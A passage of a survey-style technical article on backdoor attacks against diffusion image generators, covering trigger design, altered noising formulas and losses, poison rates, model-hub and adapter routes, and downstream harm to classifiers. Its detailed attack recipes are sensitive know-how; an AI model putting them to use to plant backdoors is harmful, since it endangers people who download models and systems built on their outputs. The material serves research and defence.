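# Backdoor attacks on generative image models and their downstream consequences

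## Image generators, backdoors and the ways generated images are reused

A backdoor attack on an image generator plants hidden behaviour in the model. The generator works normally for almost everyone, but when its input meets a condition the attacker chose, it produces what the attacker wanted, such as a fixed picture, a swapped object or a small mark in one corner. Researchers described such attacks on image classifiers in 2017 and extended them to diffusion models, which most text-to-image tools use, in 2022 and 2023. The damage can go beyond the picture, because people publish generated images, train other models on them and run generators inside larger systems.

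### How a diffusion model makes an image

A generator is any model that produces images from random noise alone or with guidance from a text prompt, a class label or another image. A diffusion model is a generator that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains.

Training runs in the opposite direction. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, took real images and added a little Gaussian noise to each, 1,000 times over, until nothing of the picture was left. Nobody has to work through those steps one at a time, since many small Gaussian noises add up to one larger one. If x₀ is the clean image and ε the noise, the image at step t is

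x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. At the step where ᾱ_t is 0.25, each pixel is half its original value plus 0.87 times a random number. The denoising network, a U-Net in this case and a transformer in some later models, receives x_t and the step number and estimates ε. Training reduces the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², where ε_θ is the network's estimate, averaged over images, steps and noise.

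To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, it runs the network to estimate the noise, subtracts part of that estimate and adds back a little fresh noise, repeating until step 0. Nothing in this loop checks which image is forming, so the result depends on what the network was trained to associate with the input. The earliest diffusion backdoors exploited this by altering the noise process for marked inputs.

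Diffusion on full-size pixels is slow. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that an earlier model takes about five days to produce 50,000 samples on one high-end graphics processor. The paper's solution is to compress images with an autoencoder of the kind usually called a VAE. The encoder shrinks each training image to a small grid of numbers, called the latent. Diffusion takes place on that grid, and the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. Because the compressor discards detail that people barely perceive, it may also remove the faint pixel patterns that some attackers rely on.

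To follow a prompt, an image generator also needs a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers. Cross-attention layers in the denoising network then let each region of the emerging image draw on the relevant words. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) describes Stable Diffusion, the open model used in many of the experiments, as having three main parts: a text encoder, a compressor and a denoising network. At each step, Stable Diffusion estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without, then exaggerates the difference so that the image follows the prompt more closely. Some generators have several text encoders, and *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) examines how much each contributes to an attack.

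### Backdoor, trigger and target

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. It appears only in response to a pattern, word or other condition the attacker chose, called the trigger. The output the attacker wants is called the target. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) gives the example of a generator that draws Starbucks imagery whenever the prompt contains "coffee". Because "coffee" is an everyday word, users would activate the backdoor without knowing it.

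*The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) formally defines two goals for the attacker. The first, target fidelity, is that triggered inputs produce samples from the target distribution. The second, attack stealth, is that ordinary inputs produce the same distribution of images as a generator without a backdoor would. Attacks on diffusion models still pursue both goals, often by adding two terms to the training loss, one for the target and one for normal behaviour.

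A backdoor can make a generator go wrong in more ways than a classifier, whose only possible error is a wrong label. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for these attacks, sorts the targets into five types: a fixed image, a patch stamped on an otherwise normal image, an added object, a replaced object and an added style. *Tuning Just Enough* also includes a target that changes the action in a scene.

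*Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no secret word in the prompt. An ordinary request for one class, such as "golf ball", makes the generator produce a correct picture of a golf ball with a faint pattern in it. A classifier later trained on such pictures may learn to treat the pattern as a sign of "golf ball". The pattern is therefore both the generator's target and the classifier's trigger.

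Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model trained on them learns what the attacker wants. A backdoor is one possible result. Poisoning may also only make the model worse, which an ordinary accuracy test will reveal. An attacker who can edit a model's weights can insert a backdoor without poisoning any data.

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, contrast dirty-label with clean-label attacks, which differ in how easily a person can spot the poisoned examples. A dirty-label attacker might stamp a pattern on stop signs and label them as speed limits, a mismatch that anyone who looks will notice. In a clean-label attack, every altered image still matches its label or caption. For example, the attacker stamps the pattern on genuine speed-limit signs and leaves the label unchanged. This is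 harder to make work because a network can recognise a speed-limit sign by its appearance without learning the pattern. Some attackers therefore distort the marked images slightly, so that the pattern is easier to learn than the sign's appearance.

In a jailbreak, the attacker perturbs a prompt or an input image to get a generator past its safety checker without altering the model (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *Responsible Diffusion*). Researchers have also found malware in model files on public hubs. This is program code that runs on the user's computer when the file loads, and it can do harm even if the user never generates an image. The backdoors discussed here are in the model's weights, so a scan for malicious code won't detect them.

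### Where an attacker gets in

The most direct way for an attacker to spread a backdoor is to publish a model that contains one. People upload and download models and adapters on public sites called model hubs, such as Hugging Face and Civitai, and many users have no realistic alternative to downloading. Rawat and colleagues note that StyleGAN, an older generator of faces, took up to 40 GPU-days to train. An attacker who tampers with a finished model avoids most of that computation and may not need the original training data. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, found that fine-tuning a clean diffusion model (training it a little further) is enough to plant a backdoor. Lu and colleagues report that training a latent diffusion model from scratch on 200 image classes can take hundreds of GPU-hours, while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion took them about one. *Backdoor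 Sentinel* (2026) describes an attack named EvilEdit that modifies a small number of parameters in the cross-attention layers, without any training or data.

A contractor whom the victim pays to train a model has the same access. Zhai and colleagues assume in both situations that the attacker controls the training but does not know what data the victim will use for testing.

A narrower attack changes only the text encoder and leaves the denoising network alone. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) shows that small changes to the encoder can make it treat a prompt containing a trigger as a different description. The attacker needs write access to the encoder's weights and a victim who installs the altered version. Other systems, such as image search, also use encoders of this sort, so the tampering could affect them too. Zhai and colleagues object that the method has limited control over the image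 because it doesn't change the diffusion process. The objection is fair for pixel-level marks, but less so for targets that a sentence can describe.

Adapters make attacks even easier. An adapter is a small add-on file, such as a LoRA, that changes a generator's behaviour without replacing its weights. People mostly use adapters and related personalisation methods to teach a generator a new face, object or style from a few pictures. According to *Backdoor Sentinel*, attackers can plant backdoors through two of these methods, textual inversion and DreamBooth, with only a few samples. The victim then loads the attacker's add-on into a trustworthy base model.

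Poisoning the training data requires the least access, because the attacker never touches the model and only has to place images and captions where someone else will collect them. Truong and colleagues regard this as a persistent weakness of diffusion models, because developers gather training data at large scale from diverse open sources. *BadAction* (2026) lists a published attack that causes copyright breaches through poisoned data alone, without changing the victim's fine-tuning procedure. With so little access, however, the attacker cannot control how many poisoned examples the victim keeps or how long training runs.

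After an attacker plants a backdoor, something still has to activate it. Rawat and colleagues grade the attacker's power to do so from full control of the generator's input, through knowledge of the random seed, to no control at all. An attacker can make activation more likely by supplying sample code that fixes the seed. Truong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also wait until a model is popular and then publish the trigger for anyone to use. Rawat and colleagues also predict that a company will withdraw a generator once it learns that the model could produce offensive images, even if the model never has, but they cite no case of this.

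### From classifiers to diffusion models

Backdoor attacks began with classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who outsources training or downloads a model from a repository, checks its accuracy on clean test images and accepts it. They trained a detector of US traffic signs on data that included stop signs with a small yellow square, labelled as speed-limit signs. On clean images the backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, so it would have passed the user's check. When the yellow square was present, it labelled 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

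In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) extended backdoor attacks from models that output labels to models that output images. They attacked autoencoders, which compress and rebuild a picture, and generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. For the autoencoder, a coloured square in the input picture made the output a fixed image or the negative of the input. A GAN's input is a list of random numbers, so the attacker put the trigger there by setting the last number to −100, a value that ordinary sampling will practically never produce. The team trained the generator against two of these second networks, one trained on the normal images and one on the target images.

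That method required control over the whole training run. A year later, Rawat and colleagues showed that an attacker could corrupt a finished GAN with modest computing effort, which made the download scenario more plausible. They also argued that a company that had used a corrupted generator to enlarge its training data might have to prove that no target image had slipped in, or scrap the models it had built.

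Backdoor attacks on diffusion models followed within months of the models' popular success. *Rickrolling the Artist*, which appeared in November 2022, alters the text encoder. BadDiffusion, which Chou and colleagues introduced that December, teaches the denoising network to respond to a mark in the starting noise. In 2023 Zhai and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion's denoising network to respond to words in the prompt, in as few as 2,000 training iterations. Researchers have since extended these attacks to video generators and, as *BadAction* reports, to simulated worlds for self-driving cars.

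### Three routes from picture to damage

In a hypothetical case, a small company builds software that recognises traffic signs. It has too few photographs of signs in snow and fog, so it downloads a traffic-sign generator that an attacker has uploaded to a model hub.

Suppose first that the company uses the pictures as training data. Following the steps that Lu and colleagues set out, the attacker trained the generator before release on sign images in which only the speed-limit signs carried a faint pattern. The company requests equal numbers of stop signs, speed limits and warnings, and every picture it receives matches its label. It mixes them with its own photographs and trains a downstream classifier, meaning an image classifier that learns from a generator's images or receives them as input while running. If the attack works, the classifier learns that the pattern means "speed limit".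 The attacker then adds the pattern to an image of a stop sign so that the classifier labels it a speed limit. The pattern has to be in the training images of the class that the attacker wants the classifier to name, so an inspector who examined only the generated stop signs would not find it. Lu and colleagues add their patterns to digital test images, which does not show that a pattern would survive printing, weather and a moving camera.

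The company might instead run the generator inside its product. Some systems pass each incoming picture through a diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it, to remove any tampering before the image reaches the classifier. Truong and colleagues discuss this use, called adversarial purification, along with systems that certify a classifier's robustness, and warn that a successful attack on the diffusion model can disable the whole defence. In the invented case, the purifier alters a camera image of a stop sign with the trigger so that the classifier labels it a speed limit sign. The classifier itself may have no backdoor, and retraining it on better data would not help because the fault is in the diffusion model.

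The last possibility does not involve a classifier. A driving school might use the same generator to illustrate a handbook. If a prompt happens to contain the trigger, the page could be printed with a wrong sign, a company logo or an obscene image. This would harm readers and the publisher, or a third party if the target is a copyrighted drawing or a real person's face. Truong and colleagues mention advertising and fake news as possible uses for an attacker, and Zhai and colleagues describe innocent-looking prompts that get past a filter and return pornography.

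The routes differ in who has to act after the download. When generated images are used as training data, the victim's normal requests must produce images with the pattern, and the attacker must later gain access to the classifier's input. When the generator is part of a running system, the attacker needs access to the incoming image. When generated images are published, a user must first enter the trigger, knowingly or by chance, and someone must then fail to notice the result or not care about it.

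### What the studies measure

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that give the attacker's result. It depends on whether the study counts inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class. Suppose the sign company has 1,000 test photographs, 100 of which show speed-limit signs, and the attacker's pattern is added to all of them. If the classifier labels 540 of the other 900 as speed-limit signs, the rate is 60%. A study that also counted the 100 genuine speed-limit signs as successes would report 64%. For a generator, the inputs are triggered prompts or noise, and the study needs a way to judge whether the target appeared. Lin and colleagues use pixel error for fixed images and, for other targets, an image classifier or the language model GPT-4o.

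A trigger can also cause errors in a model that has no backdoor. In Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign experiments, the yellow square trigger reduced a clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. An attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the same trigger has also been tested on a clean model.

Clean accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. Lu and colleagues trained a classifier partly on images from a backdoored generator, and its clean accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 93.8% for a classifier trained only on real photographs. A user who checked clean accuracy before and after adding the generated images would have concluded that they improved the classifier.

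FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far generated images are from a reference set, and a lower score means they are closer. A standard image-recognition network reduces each image to a list of features, and FID compares the averages and spread of those features in the two sets. For a single feature, if the reference images average 5 with a standard deviation of 2 and the generated images average 6 with a standard deviation of 4, the distance is (6 − 5)² + (4 − 2)² = 5. The score depends on the reference set, and Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against their training images and 5.24 against their test images with the same generator. Because FID averages over all the images, a good score shows that general image quality survived an attack, but it is no evidence that a generator is clean. In one set of experiments by Lu and colleagues, a clean generator scored 9.03 and backdoored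 ones scored between 8.99 and 9.47.

Suppose a study reports that a generator produces its target for 95% of triggered inputs. This does not imply a 95% risk to a classifier trained on the generator's images, for two reasons.

A backdoor's stealth can keep it from contaminating training data made with the generator. Rawat and colleagues prove that if the target images lie wholly outside the range of normal output, a perfectly stealthy backdoor requires a trigger that ordinary sampling hits with probability zero. A company that generates a million training images in the usual way will then get only clean ones, however reliably the backdoor works when someone activates it. The attacker's pattern enters the training set only if the backdoor responds to normal requests, as in *Data-Chain Backdoor*.

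The other reason is that a pattern can be present in the pictures and still have little effect on a classifier trained on them. Lu and colleagues compared adding several patterns directly to real training photographs with passing them on through a generator trained from scratch. With SIG, a pattern of regular stripes, the attack success rate against the classifier was 96.80% when the pattern was added directly and 99.61% through the generator. With Narcissus, a finer pattern, the rate fell from 98.79% to 63.29%, although the Narcissus generator had the better FID of the two. Straightforward fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion with another fine pattern gave a rate of 2.5%.

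Xiang and colleagues had a related difficulty when they added pixel-level patterns to already generated images. They suggest that these images remain so easy to recognise that the classifier relies little on the pattern. With the pattern present, a clean classifier's average confidence in the correct class was 0.45 on generated images and 0.33 on natural ones for a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. For a dataset of pets, the figures were 0.30 and 0.29, which supports the explanation much less.

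Finding out whether a backdoor reaches a classifier therefore requires an experiment that includes the classifier. The table lists the main kinds of evidence and the question each can be used to answer.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Tests of a generator alone, with and without the trigger | Does the trigger produce the target, and do ordinary images stay normal? |
| A classifier trained on generated images, then tested on triggered pictures | Does the backdoor pass into the classifier? |
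| A backdoored generator running inside a classification system | Does a triggered input change the system's decision? |
| Comparison of outputs with protected works or real faces | Does the generator reproduce a particular work or person? |
| Studies with human viewers | Do people notice the manipulation, and how do they respond to it? |
| Surveys of model hubs and public datasets | Has anyone found such attacks outside the laboratory? |

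## Mathematical analysis and first experiments with triggers in the starting noise

The first experiments with diffusion backdoors tested a generator on its own and put the trigger in the random noise from which a picture starts. BadDiffusion, by Chou and colleagues, is the simplest of these attacks. Later attacks changed its formula, its trigger or the program that runs the model, but kept the idea of a second noising process that ends in the trigger.

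### How BadDiffusion changes the noise

The ordinary noising formula, given earlier, is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Its mean is √ᾱ_t times the image and its variance is 1 − ᾱ_t.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker chooses a trigger, such as a grey box, and a target y, such as a picture of a hat. For some share of the training examples, the poison rate, the attacker pastes the trigger onto an ordinary training photograph to make a trigger image r. The noised version of such an example is

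x′_t = √ᾱ_t · y + (1 − √ᾱ_t) · r + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

When ᾱ_t is 0.25, its square root is 0.5, so the mean is half target and half trigger image, and the variance is 0.75. A pixel with the value 0.8 in the target and −0.4 in the trigger image has a mean of 0.2, to which the formula adds 0.87 times a random number. At the first step, the mean is almost entirely the target. At the last step, it is the trigger image, and the variance is almost 1.

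Subtracting r from both sides shows why a network can learn to reverse this:

x′_t − r = √ᾱ_t · (y − r) + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

This is the ordinary formula again, with every image measured from r instead of from zero. The victim's program, however, doesn't know about r. At each step it subtracts a fixed multiple of whatever noise the network reports. For the picture to drift from the trigger to the target, the network's estimate must therefore include the missing shift as well as the noise. The right estimate is ε + λ_t · r, where

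λ_t = (1 − √α_t) · √(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 − α_t)

and α_t is the single-step version of ᾱ_t, always close to 1. The fraction simplifies to roughly half of √(1 − ᾱ_t), or 0.43 in the worked step. It depends on the noise schedule and not on the trigger, a regularity that Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, use to reconstruct unknown triggers from a suspect model.

The training loss has two parts:

- for a clean example, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²
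- for a poisoned example, ‖ε + λ_t · r − ε_θ(x′_t, t)‖²

The clean part of the loss is the standard diffusion loss, so ordinary noise still produces ordinary images as long as the network can distinguish it from noise containing the trigger. This is easy when the trigger is visible. For example, if a grey box covers 14 × 14 pixels in three colour channels, it might shift each of those 588 values by 0.5. In ordinary noise, the average over the box has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the shift is about twelve times as large. At generation time, the attacker adds the trigger to the starting noise and changes nothing else in the program.

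### What the first experiments found

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a public model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes, for 50 epochs (passes through the data). They generated 10,000 images from triggered noise and measured the average squared pixel difference from the target. They also computed FID from images generated without the trigger. The results below are for the hat target.

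| Poison rate | Error to target, grey box | FID, grey box | Error to target, stop sign | FID, stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 0.241 | 14.83 | 0.241 | 14.83 |
| 5% | 0.158 | 8.53 | 0.080 | 8.32 |
| 10% | 0.0070 | 8.81 | 0.0043 | 7.57 |
| 20% | 0.00001 | 8.89 | 0.0005 | 8.17 |
| 50% | 0.00001 | 10.25 | 0.00001 | 7.77 |
| 90% | 0.00001 | 19.09 | 0.000003 | 7.77 |

The paper concludes that a poison rate of 5% is enough in most settings. The table supports this only weakly, because with the grey box, the error at 5% is 0.158, still two-thirds of the error for a model without a backdoor. If successful attempts have almost no error and failed ones produce ordinary output, about one attempt in three succeeds. The attack clearly works at poison rates of 10% and above. Training time also matters. In a model trained from scratch for 400 epochs, the error fell to 0.000003 at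 a 5% poison rate, but the FID was worse, at 18.01.

Fine-tuning changes FID by itself, so the FID columns do not show that a backdoor improves a generator. The fair comparison is with a clean model fine-tuned for equally long. Chou and colleagues give a score of about 28.59 for such a model and call it better than the original's 14.83, although a higher FID is worse. The table does show that a user who compared FID before and after the backdoor was added would have accepted most of these models.

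The attack also worked on larger pictures. On CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs at 256 × 256 pixels, the trigger was a pair of eyeglasses and the target was a cat. At a 20% poison rate, the error fell from 0.385 to 0.003 and FID fell from 8.43 to 7.43. The team also tested a backdoored model on inpainting, the task of repairing damaged images. The model repaired images without the trigger and returned the target for images with it. This experiment is the most relevant to real use because the trigger is in a picture that someone else supplies.

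### More targets and more samplers

Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, asked whether a triggered generator could produce a whole category of images instead of one fixed picture. They mixed the trigger δ into the noise in a fixed proportion:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (γ · ε + (1 − γ) · δ)

Here x₀ is an image from the attacker's chosen category, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much randomness remains. Some must remain because the model uses it to generate varied images. When the team used a completely fixed white patch in the corner, a grey patch remained in the generated images.

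The CIFAR-10 experiments used three targets: horses, which the model could already generate; handwritten eights, which were not in its original training data; and a single picture of Mickey Mouse. For horses and eights, the attack success rate is the share of triggered images that a separate classifier assigns to the target category. With a Hello Kitty picture blended into the noise as the trigger, the rate was 90.1% for horses and 99.3% for eights. With a white patch as the trigger, the rate for horses was 79.3%. The classifier recognised only 90.0% of real test photographs of horses, so 90.1% is about as high as this measure allows. An ordinary CIFAR-10 generator would produce a horse roughly one time in ten without any attack. For Mickey Mouse, the error relative to the target picture was 0.00001.

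TrojDiff also has the better test of image quality. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model in the same way and obtained an FID of 4.60, against 4.59 to 4.81 for the backdoored models, so the backdoor barely affected image quality. But unlike BadDiffusion, their attack requires a special generation procedure designed by the attacker. The network is trained to predict only the noise ε, and the procedure applies the correction for the trigger. The success rates above were measured with that procedure, so they do not show what would happen if a victim ran triggered noise through an unmodified program.

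BadDiffusion depends heavily on the sampler, the program that turns the network's estimates into successive images. Faster samplers such as DDIM and DPM-Solver can omit the fresh randomness that the original sampler adds at each step, and they need 50 steps or fewer. With a stop sign as both trigger and target and a 10% poison rate, Chou and colleagues measured an error in reproducing the target of 0.009 with the original sampler and about 0.13 with the fast ones. A clean model scored 0.148, so the backdoor had almost no effect with the fast samplers.

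Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, traced this failure to a factor of one half. Written as a continuous process, the random sampler moves the image by

f(x, t) − g(t)² · ∇log q(x)

and the deterministic one by

f(x, t) − ½ · g(t)² · ∇log q(x)

where f and g come from the noise schedule and the network supplies an estimate of the gradient ∇log q. A deterministic sampler therefore gives the network's output half the weight. The trigger has to push the picture just as far as before, so the network must report a trigger correction twice as large: about 0.87 in the worked step instead of 0.43. VillanDiffusion adds a switch to the training loss that sets the correction for one type of sampler or the other. An attacker still has to match the type that victims will use.

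*VillanDiffusion* writes the altered noising in a general form, with mean α̂(t) · y + ρ̂(t) · r and variance β̂(t)², of which BadDiffusion is one case. This form also covers score-based models, an older family in which the noise grows but the image doesn't fade. It extends to text-to-image generators, where a phrase in the caption replaces the pattern in the noise. The paper presents this caption-triggered attack as the first of its kind to leave the text encoder unchanged, unlike the attack in *Rickrolling the Artist*.

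Whether the victim clips the image during sampling can matter as much as which sampler they use. In the BadDiffusion experiments, clipping the estimated image to the valid range of pixel values at each step raised the error for the hat from 0.00001 to 0.109 at a 20% poison rate and left FID unchanged. Chou and colleagues found this by accident, and report in *VillanDiffusion* that clipping works less well against their newer attacks.

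### Invisible triggers and small poison rates

*UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) replaced triggers that are easy to spot in a training set, such as a grey box or a pair of glasses, with a faint pattern spread over the whole image. The method is based on universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that make a classifier mislabel almost any photograph. The attacker trains a small network to generate a pattern that fools an image classifier, then uses that pattern as the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the trigger changed no pixel value by more than 0.04, compared with 0.47 for earlier triggers. At a poison rate of 5%, it produced the target every time in the team's tests, while VillanDiffusion succeeded 56% of the time.

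Making a trigger invisible doesn't help the attacker when the trigger is in the starting noise, because nobody looks at that noise. It does help when someone inspects the poisoned training images, when the trigger has to be in an input picture, or when a defence tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model.

In *TooBad*, Truong and Le (2026) instead choose the trigger to reduce how much the backdoor training has to change the model. Any pattern added to the starting noise pushes a clean model's output somewhere unusual, and some patterns push it closer to the target than others. Before planting the backdoor, they search for a faint pattern that already brings the clean model's output near the target. The search needs access to the victim model or a similar one, and took about five minutes, compared with two hours for 50 epochs of backdoor training.

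Their comparison on CIFAR-10 gives the share of triggered images that closely match the hat:

| Poison rate | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 2% | 1% | 2% | 94% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a poison rate of 0.2% means 100 poisoned images. TooBad also reached nearly full success within three to five epochs at a 5% poison rate. The result held for two other targets, a cat and a stop sign, and for a latent diffusion model of faces. TooBad was less effective on score-based models, where it needed a 25% poison rate to succeed 69% of the time. The older attacks failed completely on those models at poison rates below 50%.

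The two papers disagree about UIBDiffusion. At a 5% poison rate, Han and colleagues report 100% success for it and 56% for VillanDiffusion. Truong and Le report 16% and 38%, which reverses the order. Truong and Le say they made the trigger with the published settings, but differences in the training or in what counts as a match could account for some of the gap. Each team was testing a rival's method against its own. In both sets of results, success at poison rates below 10% depends heavily on the trigger. The exact figures for UIBDiffusion need an independent rerun.

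Weak triggers in the starting noise also make some false activations unavoidable. Measured along the direction of the trigger, ordinary noise follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Triggered noise follows a curve of the same width centred on the trigger's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Truong and Le's limits for CIFAR-10 allow a length of at most about 3.7. The two curves then overlap enough that any rule that catches 98% of triggered noise must also catch at least about 5% of ordinary noise. No network can do better, so a model with 98% success should draw the hat in at least one ordinary picture in twenty. Truong and Le judge ordinary output by FID, which doesn't measure how often the hat appears.

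UIBDiffusion's trigger is even weaker, with a length of 1.80 when added to an image. The attack could succeed every time and still produce normal output from ordinary noise only if the trigger in the noise were stronger than the one in the images. Visible triggers mostly avoid this problem. The earlier trigger that Han and colleagues measured had a length of 6.21, and at that distance the overlap is negligible.

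### A statistical theory of poisoning

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) centers on the same question of overlap. It begins with a two-class classifier and an attacker who can corrupt data but cannot change the training procedure. With probability ρ, the attacker shifts an example's input by a constant trigger η and changes its label to the target class. The attack counts as successful if, as the training set grows, the model's error on both ordinary and triggered inputs shrinks as fast as a clean model's error would.

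For a trigger that is long enough compared with the distance between the classes, and in the simplest case of their theorem, the limits are

error on ordinary inputs ≤ (R + C · h) / (1 − ρ)

error on triggered inputs ≤ (R + C · h) / ρ

R is the model's error on the whole poisoned mixture, and it normally falls as the training set grows. C is a constant. The quantity h is the share of ordinary examples that lie more than a quarter of the trigger's length from the centre of their class, measured along the trigger's direction. It is small when the trigger is long and ordinary data varies little in that direction.

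If ρ is 1%, the first limit is 1.01 times the sum in brackets and the second is 100 times the same sum. A small poisoned share hardly harms ordinary performance, which keeps the attack hidden, but it suffices for triggered inputs only if there is enough data to make R small and the trigger is distinctive enough to make h small. These are upper limits, so a particular attack may do better. Wang and colleagues leave open how far the share can shrink towards zero as the data grows, and conjecture that the answer depends on both the data and the learning algorithm.

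In theory, the best direction for a trigger of a given length is the one in which ordinary data vary least. If the data follow a bell curve that has some width in every direction, the trigger's squared length must grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training examples. Going from a thousand examples to a million doubles the logarithm, so the trigger must be about 1.4 times as long. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, any trigger in that direction succeeds, however small. For example, if photographs of digits always have black corners, a very slightly grey corner pixel can be a trigger because it never appears in ordinary data. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why invisible triggers work on image classifiers, since natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values.

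Their simulations agree with the theory. They drew 100 points from two classes side by side, poisoned 20% of them and varied the trigger. Longer triggers gave lower error, and the error on triggered points was lowest when the trigger pointed at right angles to the line between the classes, the direction in which the data varied least. On CIFAR-10, a corner patch with a pixel value of 15 out of 255 fooled a classifier 87% of the time, and one with a value of 30 did so 99% of the time.

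Wang and colleagues extend the result to conditional generators by replacing the classifier's label with a whole image. The input is now a condition, such as a class label, and the model learns which images go with it. They prove that if ordinary conditions never vary in some direction, a trigger of any size in that direction can make the model produce the attacker's images without affecting its other outputs. They tested this with a diffusion model trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits labelled 0 to 9. They added an eleventh label, "10", and paired it with sevens that had a small square in the corner. The model generated such sevens when given the new label and normal digits otherwise, with a squared error below 0.01 in both cases.

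This is the easiest possible case, because no ordinary user would enter the label "10" and a generator that learns ten labels can be expected to learn an eleventh. The experiment agrees with the theorem but does not test faint triggers or very small shares of poisoned data, where the theory would be most useful.

The theorem also doesn't describe triggers in the starting noise, which varies equally in every direction and so has no unused direction for a tiny trigger to occupy. The proofs don't cover an attacker who rewrites the noising formula. They also don't account for how close a clean model already brings the trigger to the target, which is the source of TooBad's advantage. Wang and colleagues' account fits prompts and labels better, because a rare word or an unused label provides the unused direction that the theorem requires.

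### When an attacker can control the input

All the attacks on starting noise assume that the attacker trains or fine-tunes the model and then publishes it or hands it to a client. *TrojDiff* opens by warning about training data collected from open sources, but its attacker controls the training. *VillanDiffusion* states that traditional data poisoning does not work on diffusion models. An attacker who only places images on websites cannot change the noising formula in someone else's training run.

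This affects how much a low poison rate matters. Truong and Le argue that a low rate makes backdoors a realistic risk rather than a theoretical one. But an attacker who fine-tunes the model can poison as much of the data as they like, so for them the benefits of TooBad are shorter training and less damage to ordinary images. A low rate would matter much more to an attacker who can slip in only a few files, but that attacker would also need the victim to train with the altered loss.

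The more common objection is that ordinary use of the published model won't activate the backdoor. In text-to-image use, a person types a prompt and the program draws the noise itself, and a grey box will never appear in that noise by chance. Anyone who wants the target must insert the trigger deliberately, and will usually be the only one to see the result. Rawat and colleagues' proof suggests that such a backdoor also stays out of training images generated in the usual way. TEMPO-Diffusion, a later attack on classifiers that learn from generated images, is a response to this objection.

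An attacker who controls the victim's software could add the trigger to the starting noise, but would have little need for the backdoor, because the same access lets them make the program return any picture without touching the model. The backdoor would only help conceal the attack, since a few lines of code that add a pattern to the noise look more innocent than a stored copy of the target. TrojDiff needs more than those few lines, because the attacker's own sampler also has to run. An online service that lets customers supply their own starting noise would give the attacker a better opportunity. As a customer, the attacker could make the service produce an offensive picture and publish it as evidence against the company.

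Han and colleagues justify their focus on noise by arguing that a defender can remove prompt-based backdoors by cleaning the text encoder. That works only if the backdoor is in the encoder. The backdoors that VillanDiffusion triggers through captions are in the denoising network, and an attacker can activate them without controlling the noise.

The assumption is most plausible when the generator takes an image as input, because outsiders routinely choose that image. A customer can upload a photograph for repair or editing, and an adversarial purifier processes whatever the camera captures. The BadDiffusion inpainting test shows that a trigger in a picture can work. However, the noise that a purifier adds to the incoming image masks part of the trigger. At the step where ᾱ_t is 0.25, a change of 0.04 in a pixel shrinks to 0.02, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87. A pair of glasses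 would survive this noise far better than a pattern designed to be invisible.

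## Experiments on text-to-image models with triggers in the prompt

When the trigger is in the prompt, anyone who types it activates the backdoor, without having to alter the starting noise. Researchers have planted such backdoors in the text encoder, in the denoising network and in small adapter files. In nearly all their experiments, the team plants the backdoor, writes prompts that contain the trigger, generates images and counts how many show the target. A high count shows that the trigger works, but not how often real users would type it or what would happen to the image afterwards.

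### An altered text encoder

In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4 by retraining only its text encoder. Their usual trigger was a look-alike letter, such as a Cyrillic "o" in place of a Latin one. The two letters have different character codes, so the encoder processes them as different input.

The method uses two copies of the encoder. The clean copy, E, stays fixed and acts as a teacher. The altered copy, Ẽ, learns to imitate it, with one exception. When a prompt v contains the trigger, Ẽ has to produce the numbers that E would produce for a description y of the attacker's choosing. Training therefore reduces two losses together:

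backdoor loss = average of d(E(y), Ẽ(v with trigger))

utility loss = average of d(E(w), Ẽ(w))

total loss = utility loss + β · backdoor loss

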